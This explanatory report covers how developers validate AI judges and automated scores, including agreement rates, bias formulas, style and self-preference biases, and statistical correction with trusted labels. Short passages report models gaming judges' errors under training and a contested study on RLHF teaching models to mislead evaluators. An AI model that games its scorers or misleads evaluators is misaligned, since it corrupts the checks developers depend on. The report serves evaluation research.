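# Validating automated evaluation scores when humans cannot judge the outputs

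## How AI outputs are scored, and where human checking runs out

Developers score the outputs of AI models to compare models, decide whether a new version is fit for release, and train the next one. Until a few years ago, people supplied most of these scores, either by judging outputs directly or by writing down the right answers in advance. Programs and other AI models now supply a large share of them. An *automated score* is a score that a program or AI model gives to an AI output without a person deciding it. The *model under test* is the AI model whose outputs are being scored.

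Developers want a score to measure an output's *true quality*, such as whether a proof is correct, whether medical advice would help the patient, or whether an experiment would work. An output has a true quality even if no one can observe it. To validate a score, a developer normally gets a *trusted label* for each output in a sample and compares the labels with the scores. A trusted label is a verdict from a source accepted as correct, such as an expert, a proof checker or an experiment. Validation becomes difficult when no person can supply the label.

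### Where a score comes from

The simplest way to score AI outputs is to compare them with an answer key. For a multiple-choice test, someone records the right option for each question, and a program checks the model's choices against those answers. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, describes the same method for fraud detection, where analysts label a set of transactions once and can then use it to test any number of models. An answer key works as long as someone can list the right answers, but nobody could list every acceptable response to an open-ended request.

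An automatic test checks what an output does. For example, one problem in HumanEval, a set of programming problems from OpenAI, is to write a function that takes some numbers and a threshold and reports whether any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. The scoring program runs the function on seven prepared inputs, and the function passes only if it returns the expected value every time. The advantage of this method is that quite different programs can pass, but a program that is right on those seven inputs and wrong on others will also pass.

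Essays, summaries and advice can't be checked against an answer key or an automated test, so developers turned to human raters, who pick the better of two answers, give a grade, or work down a list of criteria. Raters are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another, as You, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*. Developers therefore began using AI *judges*, which are AI models that score or compare the outputs of AI models. A person may need hours to read a book before grading a summary of it, while a judge returns a grade in seconds. Huyen cites a report by LangChain, a company that makes tools for building AI applications, which found that judges did 58 percent of the evaluations on its platform in 2023.

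A judge can evaluate answers in several ways. The simplest is to give a single answer a score, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between these methods. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while single scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the developer changes the judge. A developer can also give the judge a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria (five points for the correct diagnosis, three for mentioning the drug interaction), and add up the points.

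The developer can also give the judge a worked solution for reference. Zheng and colleagues tried this on ten maths questions, judging each twice with the order of the answers swapped. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When GPT-4 first solved the problem separately and the researchers added that solution to the judging prompt, it did so in only 3 of 20. On at least one elementary problem, GPT-4 could find the right answer when asked only to solve it, but still misjudged when shown a wrong answer.

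In all of these forms, the judge's only evidence is what the prompt contains. You et al. write this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output, C is the supplied context (rubric, reference, instructions) and ŷ is the verdict. Suppose an AI agent reports that it has fixed a bug and updated a database. Here x includes the report but not the code or the database. A judge with tools can open the files, rerun the code or look up a cited source, and use each finding to choose the next check. The survey compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains over judges without tools. But those benchmarks mostly measure agreement with preferences, and looking things up probably helps more in other kinds of evaluation.

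### How developers validate a judge

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones, a practice that goes back largely to the same 2023 study. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions in eight categories, and had six models answer them. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better, and GPT-4 judged the same kind of pairs. The *agreement rate* is generally the share of outputs on which a judge's verdict matches the trusted label, but in this study it was the probability that the judge and a randomly chosen person picked the same answer. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The figures were 66% and 63% when ties were counted. The natural inference was that GPT-4 could stand in for another human rater.

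In the study by Zheng and colleagues, agreement between GPT-4 and people ranged from 70% when the two models being compared were close in ability to nearly 100% when one was far better, so the overall figure depends on which models are compared. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 may help people judge better. It could equally be a sign that people defer to a fluent explanation, and most of the questions had no independent fact that could settle which interpretation was right.

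The procedure is now routine. For *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems that act in the physical world recognise and respond to risks, two experts scored 400 responses independently and then resolved their disagreements, and the researchers measured several judges against the resulting consensus. Standards for what counts as a pass vary a good deal. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), three evaluators marked 60 examples with the same rubric as the judge. The correlation between their marks and the judge's was 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none, and the paper describes this as "practically meaningful agreement". That is generous. A correlation of 0.34 leaves almost nine tenths of the variation in the human marks unaccounted for. (Even high agreement can mislead, for statistical reasons that the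 next section takes up.)

These checks all depend on the human verdicts being right. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues make this point in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), using two terms from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it reflects what it is supposed to measure. Agreement between a new measure and an old one is evidence of validity only if the old one was valid, and they doubt that human ratings of text are valid. They cite a review of twenty years of such ratings, which found that researchers defined their criteria inconsistently or not at all. Checking automated judges against each other doesn't solve the problem. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) warns that two models may agree that a response is balanced when a domain expert would conclude something else.

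### Three ways human verdicts fail

Human verdicts on hard outputs can fail because the rater cannot tell whether an output is correct, because checking it would take an impractical amount of effort, or because a wrong output persuades the rater. These problems call for different remedies, though people often group them as tasks "too hard for humans to evaluate".

Experts who cannot tell which outputs are right tend to disagree with each other. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated analyses of a lung cancer task written by ordinary AI agents and by agents with extra instructions. On average, two experts' ratings of the same analysis differed by more than the gap the study was trying to measure between the two kinds of agent. This only suggests that the experts could not judge the analyses, since the rating form may have been poor or the analyses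 too similar. A cleaner test compares expert judgments with known answers. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 experts predicted which of two AI research ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks, and their predictions were checked against the actual results. In language processing, a fine-tuned model with a tool for finding papers was right 64.4% of the time and beat the experts by a large margin. If the experts' verdicts had been used as trusted labels, the model would have scored lower for disagreeing with them, even though it was the better predictor.

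Mathematics is a current example of a field where human checking can take an impractical amount of effort. The Erdős problems database, a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, holds dozens of AI-written proofs. According to Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, many are probably correct, but in a substantial number of cases no expert has volunteered to check them, and several of the people who submitted proofs have said they are not qualified to do so. The right specialist could presumably settle any one of these given enough time, but such specialists are few, and *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes their checking as slow and error-prone. A single proof can also be very long. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on the fluid-equation proof of September 2026, calls for human referees to read all 166 pages of it and inspect the computer-checked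 certificate. Tao expects AI-written proofs to accumulate faster than anyone can verify them. Formal proof checkers relieve part of this burden, as a later section explains.

Being persuaded by a wrong output is worse for a human checker than being unable to judge it, because persuasion pushes the verdict in a particular direction. Researchers in France and Italy asked people questions with and without wrong AI advice, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Accuracy fell from 27% without the advice to 9% with it. People who couldn't judge the advice and ignored it would have stayed at 27%. With the advice, confidence also rose from 30% to 76%, and the share of people willing to answer "I don't know" dropped from 44% to 3%.

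A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model instructed to argue for or against it. The models shifted beliefs substantially in both directions. Participants rated the model that argued for the conspiracy as more informative than the one that argued against it, although a later correction undid its effect on their beliefs. Raters can also be swayed by superficial features. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) treated dense answers with many references as good ones, whether or not the references were credible.

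In these persuasion experiments, someone chose to show people a wrong or misleading answer. It is less clear whether ordinary training produces persuasive errors by itself. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people approve of. After this training, evaluators accepted bad answers more often, by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. The incentive to mislead is clear in theory, but this study is weak evidence of its size.

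A developer can average over more raters if they are guessing, though this adds little information, or pay them to spend longer if they lack time. Neither helps much when a wrong answer is persuasive, because raters who all find it convincing will all give the same wrong verdict.

### Why checking is sometimes easier than producing

Solving a sudoku can take an hour, but checking the completed grid takes a minute, because the checker only has to confirm that each row, column and box contains every digit once. If all AI outputs were this much easier to check than to produce, people could verify work well beyond what they could do themselves, and human checking would run out much later.

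*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that when a question has exactly one correct answer, checking an answer can never be much harder than producing one. Anyone who can produce the correct answer can check a proposed one by comparing the two, but someone who can only check would have to try possible answers one at a time until one passed. Producing is therefore computationally harder, assuming P ≠ NP (roughly, that there are problems a computer cannot solve quickly even though it can check their solutions quickly).

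The argument fails when many answers are acceptable, because writing one good essay doesn't show whether a different essay is also good. The paper compares the set of acceptable answers to a dartboard. A larger board is easier for a writer to hit, but a checker must still judge darts that land near the edge, and drawing the exact edge may be as hard as ever.

Evidence from hard mathematics is fairly encouraging. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to open-ended problems and then checked their own solutions step by step. Measured against human annotators' labels, all three judged steps correctly more often than they had produced correct steps, except on a few problems. This comparison slightly overstates the models' skill at checking. A model that approved every step would be right exactly as often as its steps were correct, so only accuracy above that rate shows skill in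 checking.

An AI model can write a research plan in a minute, but checking the plan is much harder than checking a sudoku grid. The grid contains everything the checker needs, whereas a plan's quality depends on what would happen if someone carried it out. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) observes that an idea can be novel and well argued and still fail when someone tries it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate research proposals that a Claude model had written. Before discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement on which of two proposals was better was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion, combined with keeping only the ratings that researchers felt strongly confident about, raised it to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a clear gap in score raised it to 77%. The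 best AI judge matched the labels for those remaining pairs 60% of the time. Even the 77% only measures agreement about proposals on paper and doesn't establish that the preferred proposals would have worked.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call the tasks at the difficult end of this range "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These tasks lack clear criteria, and human judgment on them is systematically flawed. People can still judge some tasks well without clear criteria. They easily recognise a picture of a bus, for example, though nobody can state precisely what makes it one. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) suggests that easy checks help explain why AI has advanced quickly in parts of mathematics and computing, while open-ended theory still needs expert attention at every step. The methods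 in the rest of this report all depend on finding an easier check that bears on a hard one, and are of little use where none exists. Examples of easier checks include confirming a single flaw that an AI critic has pointed out and noticing that two answers contradict each other.

### Ordinary outputs and selected outputs

Judges' scores also steer what models produce. Developers train a *reward model* to predict human preferences, then use its output as the reward when they train another model. They can use judges' verdicts in the same way. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that a reward model assigns a value to any string of text, sensible or not, so with too much training a model can end up producing nonsense that earns high rewards. *Gaming* means raising the automated score by exploiting its errors, without a matching rise in true quality. It can happen without any intention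 on the model's part, because training favours whatever the judge overrates, as does generating a hundred answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Bowkis and colleagues note that when human review is under similar pressure, the mistakes that survive are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

A judge that does well on a random sample of outputs may therefore do badly on outputs that its own scores helped to select, and a validation study of the MT-Bench kind measures only how well it does on the random sample. Any judge needs to be checked for how wrong it is on outputs chosen without regard to its scores, and how wrong it becomes once training or selection has favoured the outputs it scores highly.

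## Why a judge that usually agrees with trusted labels can still mislead

Suppose a judge's verdicts match the trusted labels on 85% of a random sample of outputs. The agreement rate doesn't show whether the other 15% are good outputs the judge failed, bad outputs it passed, or a mix. If it mostly passes one model's bad outputs and mostly fails another model's good ones, the weaker model can score higher, even if neither model was trained to exploit the judge.

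### Bad outputs passed and good outputs failed

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) use three numbers to describe how a judge treats a given model. They assume that every output is either good or bad, like a right or wrong answer, and that the judge either passes or fails it.

- *b* is the true pass rate, the share of the model's outputs that are good.
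- *p* is the chance that the judge passes a good output.
- *q* is the chance that the judge fails a bad output.

Bad outputs that the judge passes make up a share (1 − q)(1 − b) of all outputs and push the model's score up. Good outputs that it fails make up a share (1 − p)b and pull the score down. The *judge bias*, which is the average automated score minus the average true score, is the difference between them:

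judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

The agreement rate adds up the correct verdicts on good and bad outputs:

agreement = bp + (1 − b)q

If 60% of a model's outputs are good, a judge that passes 95% of the good outputs and rejects 70% of the bad ones will agree with the trusted labels 85% of the time and overrate the model by 9 percentage points. A judge that passes 75% of the good outputs and rejects all the bad ones will also agree 85% of the time, but it will underrate the model by 15 points. A judge can even reach high agreement without evaluating the outputs. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes everything will agree with the trusted labels 90% of the time.

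A biased judge can still rank models correctly. If it overrates every model by 9 points, the order doesn't change. The order also stays the same if p, the share of good outputs the judge passes, and q, the share of bad outputs it fails, are the same for every model. The judge's average score is then (1 − q) + (p + q − 1)b, where b is the model's true share of good outputs. This score rises with b as long as p and q add up to more than 1, although the gaps between models shrink. With p at 0.95 and q at 0.7, two models that are truly 10 points apart come out 6.5 points apart. The ranking is therefore at risk when p and q differ between models.

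### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose a developer has a test of 100 yes/no questions but no answer key, and scores each model by comparing its answers with the judge's. The judge is right on 80 questions. Model A is right on those 80 and 5 more. Model B is right on the same 85 as A and 10 more.

The judge and both models give the same answers on the 80 questions that the judge gets right, so each model scores 80 there. On the other 20, the judge's answer is wrong, and a model gets a mark only by giving the same wrong answer. Model A is wrong on 15 of them and gains 15 marks, while Model B is wrong on only 5 and gains 5, and a perfect model would gain none.

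| | True score | Score by the judge's answers | Judge bias | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 95 | +10 | 80% |
| Model B | 95 | 85 | −10 | 80% |
| Perfect model | 100 | 80 | −20 | 80% |

The agreement rate is 80% in every row, so you can't tell from it that the ranking is reversed. Dorner and colleagues prove that this complete reversal always happens when questions have two possible answers and every model under test is right wherever the judge is right. The second condition is strong, but they cite earlier work that found that when one real classifier is more accurate than another, it is also mostly better case by case.

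More answer options weaken the effect, because a model and the judge can both be wrong but pick different answers. If there were four options and wrong answers were spread evenly across the three incorrect ones, A would score about 85 and B about 82. The order would still be wrong, but the gap would be much smaller. It would widen again if models tended to make the same mistakes, which a later section discusses.

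Dorner and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They used the answers of GPT-4, which was right 84% of the time, to score Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and a series of invented models. They made each invented model by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers, so every one was better than Claude. Scoring against GPT-4's answers badly distorted the ranking. In a more realistic trial, they used Meta's Llama 3 70B, which was right 79% of the time, to score the ten models that led the test at the time. The resulting order was heavily scrambled, though not fully reversed. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, but the same problem arises whenever developers use an existing model to score one that may be better.

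Most judges grade an output directly instead of comparing it with a fixed answer of their own. The example still applies fairly closely to a judge that solves the problem first and then grades against its own solution, as GPT-4 did in the maths trial by Zheng and colleagues. When the judge's solution is wrong, it may mark a correct answer as incorrect.

### What an agreement rate guarantees

An agreement rate puts some limit on how wrong a ranking can be. A judge with agreement rate r is wrong on a share 1 − r of the outputs, so it can overrate or underrate a model by at most 1 − r, which happens when all of its errors go the same way. If it overrates one model by that much and underrates another by the same amount, the gap between them shifts by 2(1 − r). Dorner and colleagues conclude that an agreement rate of r guarantees the order of two models only if their true scores differ by more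 than 2(1 − r).

If a judge agrees with trusted labels 85% of the time on each of two models, it is guaranteed to rank them correctly only when their true scores differ by more than 30 points. Suppose one model's outputs are good 60% of the time and another's 85% of the time. If the judge wrongly passes 15 of every 100 outputs from the weaker model and wrongly fails 15 of every 100 from the stronger one, their scores are 75 and 70, which reverses a true gap of 25 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points. To guarantee the order of two models that are 2 points apart, the judge would have to agree with the labels more than 99% of the time on both.

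This is the worst case, and a judge that treats both models alike can rank them correctly with much lower agreement. A developer can't tell from the agreement rate alone which situation applies. It helps to keep the trusted labels for each model separate and count the bad outputs passed and the good outputs failed. Pooling the labels of several models, as validation studies often do, can hide opposite biases that cancel out. (A later section explains how to use such counts to correct the scores.)

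### Style, length and order

Judges probably make different errors on different models, because models differ in how they format their answers and how much they write, and judges respond to both. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured these biases in five judges and compared nine remedies. The experiments ran between April and June 2025, so newer judges may behave differently.

Soumik used pairs of answers that deserved a tie, with 50 questions for each bias. The score for length bias, for example, is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Scores run from −1 to +1, and an unbiased judge would score 0. For style bias, each pair presented the same content once as plain prose and once in markdown, which marks up text with headings, bullet points and bold type. For length bias, each pair contained a short answer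 and an expanded version that added detail but was meant to add no new facts.

The table below gives both scores for each judge, along with its agreement with people on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, first with a simple prompt and then with the remedy that worked best overall. In that remedy, the judge compares each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and each time fills in a rubric and reasons step by step. If the two verdicts differ, the judge declares a tie.

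| Judge | Style bias | Length bias | Agreement, simple prompt | Agreement, combined remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

Style bias was the largest of the three biases in every judge except Llama. Some of it may be reasonable, since headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to follow. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time on maths questions, but on creative writing Gemini preferred it only weakly and Claude had no preference. Soumik and a volunteer also judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. Every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to establish what readers prefer,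 and these two agreed on barely half the pairs.

Length bias varied more. Claude's −0.12 is a difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance. The judges that favoured longer answers weren't simply counting words. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

Testing a judge on identical answers can miss order bias, because the judge can just call a tie. In that test, no judge had a bias above 0.04 towards the answer in first place. On the MT-Bench pairs, however, judging each pair in both orders and declaring a tie when the verdicts disagreed raised the share of ties by 8 to 18 points, depending on the judge. Most of those extra ties must be pairs where the verdict changed with the order.

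Order bias harms a ranking less than its effect on agreement suggests. If each model's answers appear equally often in first and second place, the errors lower the agreement rate but largely cancel out in the scores. Errors caused by a judge's preference for a style, such as markdown, don't cancel out. A model that writes in markdown tends to do so in every answer, so it gains an advantage in every comparison with a model that writes plain prose.

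A remedy can therefore raise agreement and leave the more harmful bias in place. The combined remedy raised Claude's agreement with people on the MT-Bench pairs by 11.5 points, the largest gain for any judge on that benchmark, but its style bias went from 0.68 to 0.73 and its length bias from −0.12 to +0.14. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by about 7 points and cut its style bias to 0.49. A developer choosing between these remedies by agreement rate would pick the combined one, which didn't reduce style bias.

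How well remedies work also depends on the material. Soumik tested them on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. Judging each pair in both orders and declaring a tie when the verdicts differed lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the correct labels from 73% to 62%, since a tie is never correct on these pairs. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's agreement from 74% to 87%.

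### Judges that favour their own outputs

A judge often has to compare its own answer, or one from a closely related model, with a rival's, and it may favor its own side. Removing the names doesn't solve this problem. Mahbub and Feng note in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* that leading judges can tell their own outputs from others' without them.

It is hard to measure how much a judge favours itself, since a strong model may choose its own answer because it is better. The usual measure is the difference between the scores a judge gives itself and the scores it gives others. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, criticise this measure for mixing up bias with quality. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths and coding problems with checkable answers and found that stronger models preferred their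 own outputs mainly because those outputs were better.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much judges favor their own answers when quality is equal. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal in quality if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own both times. To allow for the judge's general tastes, they subtracted the rate at which it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own.

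Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference. It chose its own answer both times in 74% of comparisons, against a baseline of 43%, for a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19% of comparisons, against a baseline of 42%, for a bias of −0.23.

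Yang and colleagues found no clear linear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model both wrote good answers but had biases of +0.02 and +0.23. Thirteen of the 20 models could pick the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time. Of those, six noticeably favoured themselves, four noticeably favoured others and three were roughly neutral. These results don't support the paper's suggestion that stronger models tend to be more biased.

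Some of the figures probably reflect something other than self-preference. Kimi-K2-Thinking had a bias of −0.10, but it chose the same answer in both orders in only about a fifth of the baseline comparisons. It may have been choosing mostly by position, or struggling with a prompt that asked for a single letter. The measure of equal quality is also questionable because it comes from AI judges, which have their own preferences. One of these judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is made by Google, which also made two of the 20 models. Human experts who grouped answers by quality agreed with the method about 80% of the time on deliberately difficult pairs.

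The researchers also tested a remedy on four judges with strong self-preference. Each judge compared the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these won overall. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but this included a 70% drop for LongCat and much smaller drops for the other three.

A judge may also favour models related to it. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes what researchers call preference leakage, which can occur when a developer trains a model on text written by another AI model. If the judge is the model that wrote the text, its descendant or a member of the same family, it may reward the stylistic habits the new model picked up. This is hard to detect from outside because most developers don't disclose where their training text came from. For such a model, p would be higher and q lower than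 for an unrelated rival, and this difference can change a ranking.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

The formulas for bias and agreement assume that every output has one correct verdict, but many rating tasks have no single correct verdict. Whether a comment is "toxic" may depend on who reads it, and an answer can be helpful to one person and too long for another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues studied what happens when developers validate judges on such tasks in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025). They later named the problem *rating indeterminacy*, meaning that a rater could reasonably give more than one rating to the same output.

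Agreement with trusted labels can mislead when the rating form allows only one choice. Suppose people and judges label 100 comments, of which 20 are clearly toxic, 50 are clearly not, and 30 could reasonably go either way. When people have to choose, they label those 30 "not toxic". One judge gets all the clear cases right but labels the 30 borderline comments "toxic", so it agrees with people 70% of the time. Another judge gets 10 of the clear cases wrong but labels the borderline ones as people do, so it agrees 90% of the time. The usual validation would select the second judge, even though it made 10 clear mistakes and the first made none.

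Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every rating they consider reasonable and comparing the judge's set of ratings with theirs. They collected such sets from commercial AI models and estimated how often a judge that gave a negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, this rate ranged from about 10% for some judges to 53% for others. On the same task, using one standard measure of agreement to choose a judge led to GPT-3.5 Turbo being chosen over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this choice added 28 percentage points of error to the estimated share of fluent summaries.

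In the published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the researchers tested nine models on 11 rating tasks. The judges that standard validation selected performed up to 31% worse than those the researchers' own method selected. The human data were partly simulated because existing datasets record only the single rating each person chose. The researchers therefore tried a range of assumptions about how often people would have accepted another rating. When they assumed this was rare, the best standard measure did almost as well as theirs.

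The remedies take fairly little work. A developer can add a "maybe" or "tie" option and say exactly when to use it. For an existing dataset, raters can re-rate a small sample, giving both their single choice and every rating they find reasonable. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to recover most of the benefit.

None of this helps when an output has one correct verdict that nobody knows. A mathematician who can't follow a long proof might mark both "valid" and "invalid" as reasonable, but the proof is one or the other. In the model by Dorner and colleagues, b, p and q have definite values for a set of proofs, but nobody can measure them without trusted labels. For borderline toxic comments, the three numbers have no definite values until someone decides what should count as toxic. A clearer definition or a fuller record of opinion can settle how to score the comments, while the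 proof needs new evidence. A rating form can at least distinguish the two cases by offering "both are reasonable" and "I can't tell" as separate answers.

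## Correcting automated scores with a few trusted labels

A developer with a small set of trusted labels could average the labels and ignore the judge, which gives an unbiased score with a wide margin of error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out that averaging the judge's verdicts on thousands of outputs gives a precise score that may be wrong. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the labels with the judge's verdicts. The developer measures the judge's average error on the labelled outputs, then uses it to correct the judge's average on the others.

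### Measuring the judge's error and correcting for it

Suppose a developer has 10,200 outputs from one model, picks 200 at random and pays experts to label them good or bad. A judge passes or fails all 10,200. On the 200 labelled outputs, the verdicts are:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say good | 168 | 12 | 180 |
| Experts say bad | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

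The developer first calculates the judge's pass rate on the 10,000 unlabelled outputs, say 86%. On the labelled outputs, the judge passed 88% and the experts passed 90%, so the judge underrates this model by about 2 points. Adding those 2 points to 86% gives a corrected score of 88%.

In symbols, let t be 1 if the trusted label for an output is "good" and 0 if it is "bad", and let j be the judge's verdict in the same form. With N unlabelled and n labelled outputs:

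estimate = (average of j over the N outputs) + (average of t − j over the n outputs)

This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the second term cancels the judge's bias. A bad judge does make it less precise:

variance = Var(j)/N + Var(t − j)/n

The first term is tiny when N is large. The second depends on how much the judge's errors vary across outputs. The average of the labels alone has a variance of Var(t)/n, so the correction helps only if the errors vary less than the labels. In this example, the errors vary slightly more (0.0996 against 0.09). The corrected score has a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 2.1 for the labels alone, so the developer would have done better to use only the labels.

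A weight, λ, solves this problem:

estimate = (average of t over the n outputs) + λ × (average of j over the N outputs − average of j over the n outputs)

The judge passed 88% of the labelled outputs but only 86% of the others, which suggests that the random draw happened to pick slightly better outputs than usual. The weight determines how far to adjust for that. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the first formula again. Dorner and colleagues give the value that minimises the variance:

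λ* = Cov(t, j) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(j)]

Cov(t, j), the covariance, measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the labels. Here λ* is about 0.45, so the estimate is 89.1%, with a standard error of 1.9 points.

With the ideal weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the labels alone. But the developer has to estimate the weight from the same few labels, and the result can be badly wrong when the sample is small. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 labels for each model or condition. His software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15.

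The labels also have to be separate from any used to develop the judge. If a developer adjusts the judge's prompt after seeing its mistakes on the labelled outputs, the judge will be more accurate on those outputs than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a similar problem with house prices predicted from satellite images. Using the same houses to train the predictor and to correct it made the margins of error too narrow.

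### How many labels a judge can replace

A judge's value depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the trusted labels. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). In the example, ρ² is about 0.24, so the maximum multiplier is about 1.32 and the 200 labels are equivalent to at most about 264.

That figure assumes an unlimited supply of judged outputs. Arawjo gives a formula for a limited supply, where M is the total number of outputs, including the labelled ones:

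effective labels = n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/M)]

With 10,200 outputs the result is 262, and with only 1,000 it is 248.

The judge is only as useful as sixty-odd extra labels, even though it agrees with experts 90% of the time. Because 90% of the outputs are good, a judge that passed everything would agree with them just as often. The developer needs help finding the bad outputs, and only half of the 24 outputs this judge failed were bad.

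Dorner and colleagues also proved a limit for models that are at least as good as their judge. If the judge's agreement rate is at least one half and no higher than the model's true score, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 10 of them bad, and the judge gives 10 wrong verdicts, which means it agrees with the labels 99% of the time. The judge is most useful if it catches all 10 bad outputs and wrongly fails 10 good ones. Even then, half of its "fail" verdicts are wrong and ρ² is just under one half, so the judge doesn't quite double the effective number of labels.

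Dorner and colleagues showed that when the labels are a random sample and the judge gives only pass or fail verdicts, no unbiased method has a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight.

The gain can be far smaller than a factor of two. When a model correctly answers every yes/no question that the judge gets right, as in the previous section's example of a reversed ranking, the gain is at most a factor of 1.125. For Model A in that example, it is about 1.01, so 200 labels would be as useful as about 202 without the judge's scores.

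Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible multiplier on real benchmarks, using models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, it was often well below two and went above two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to two for some models but never reached it. Letting a judge give a probability instead of a plain right or wrong helped, but the multiplier stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

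A judge can increase the effective number of labels much more when checking an output is easier than producing it. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the model under test, where ε is at most 1, the limit on this increase rises to a factor of 2/ε. For example, if the model is wrong on 10% of outputs and the judge on 2%, then ε is 0.2 and the limit is a factor of 10. This limit is loose, since the largest increase under any possible mix of these errors is a factor of 5.4. With such a judge, 200 labels could still be as informative as up to about 1,080 labels used without it.

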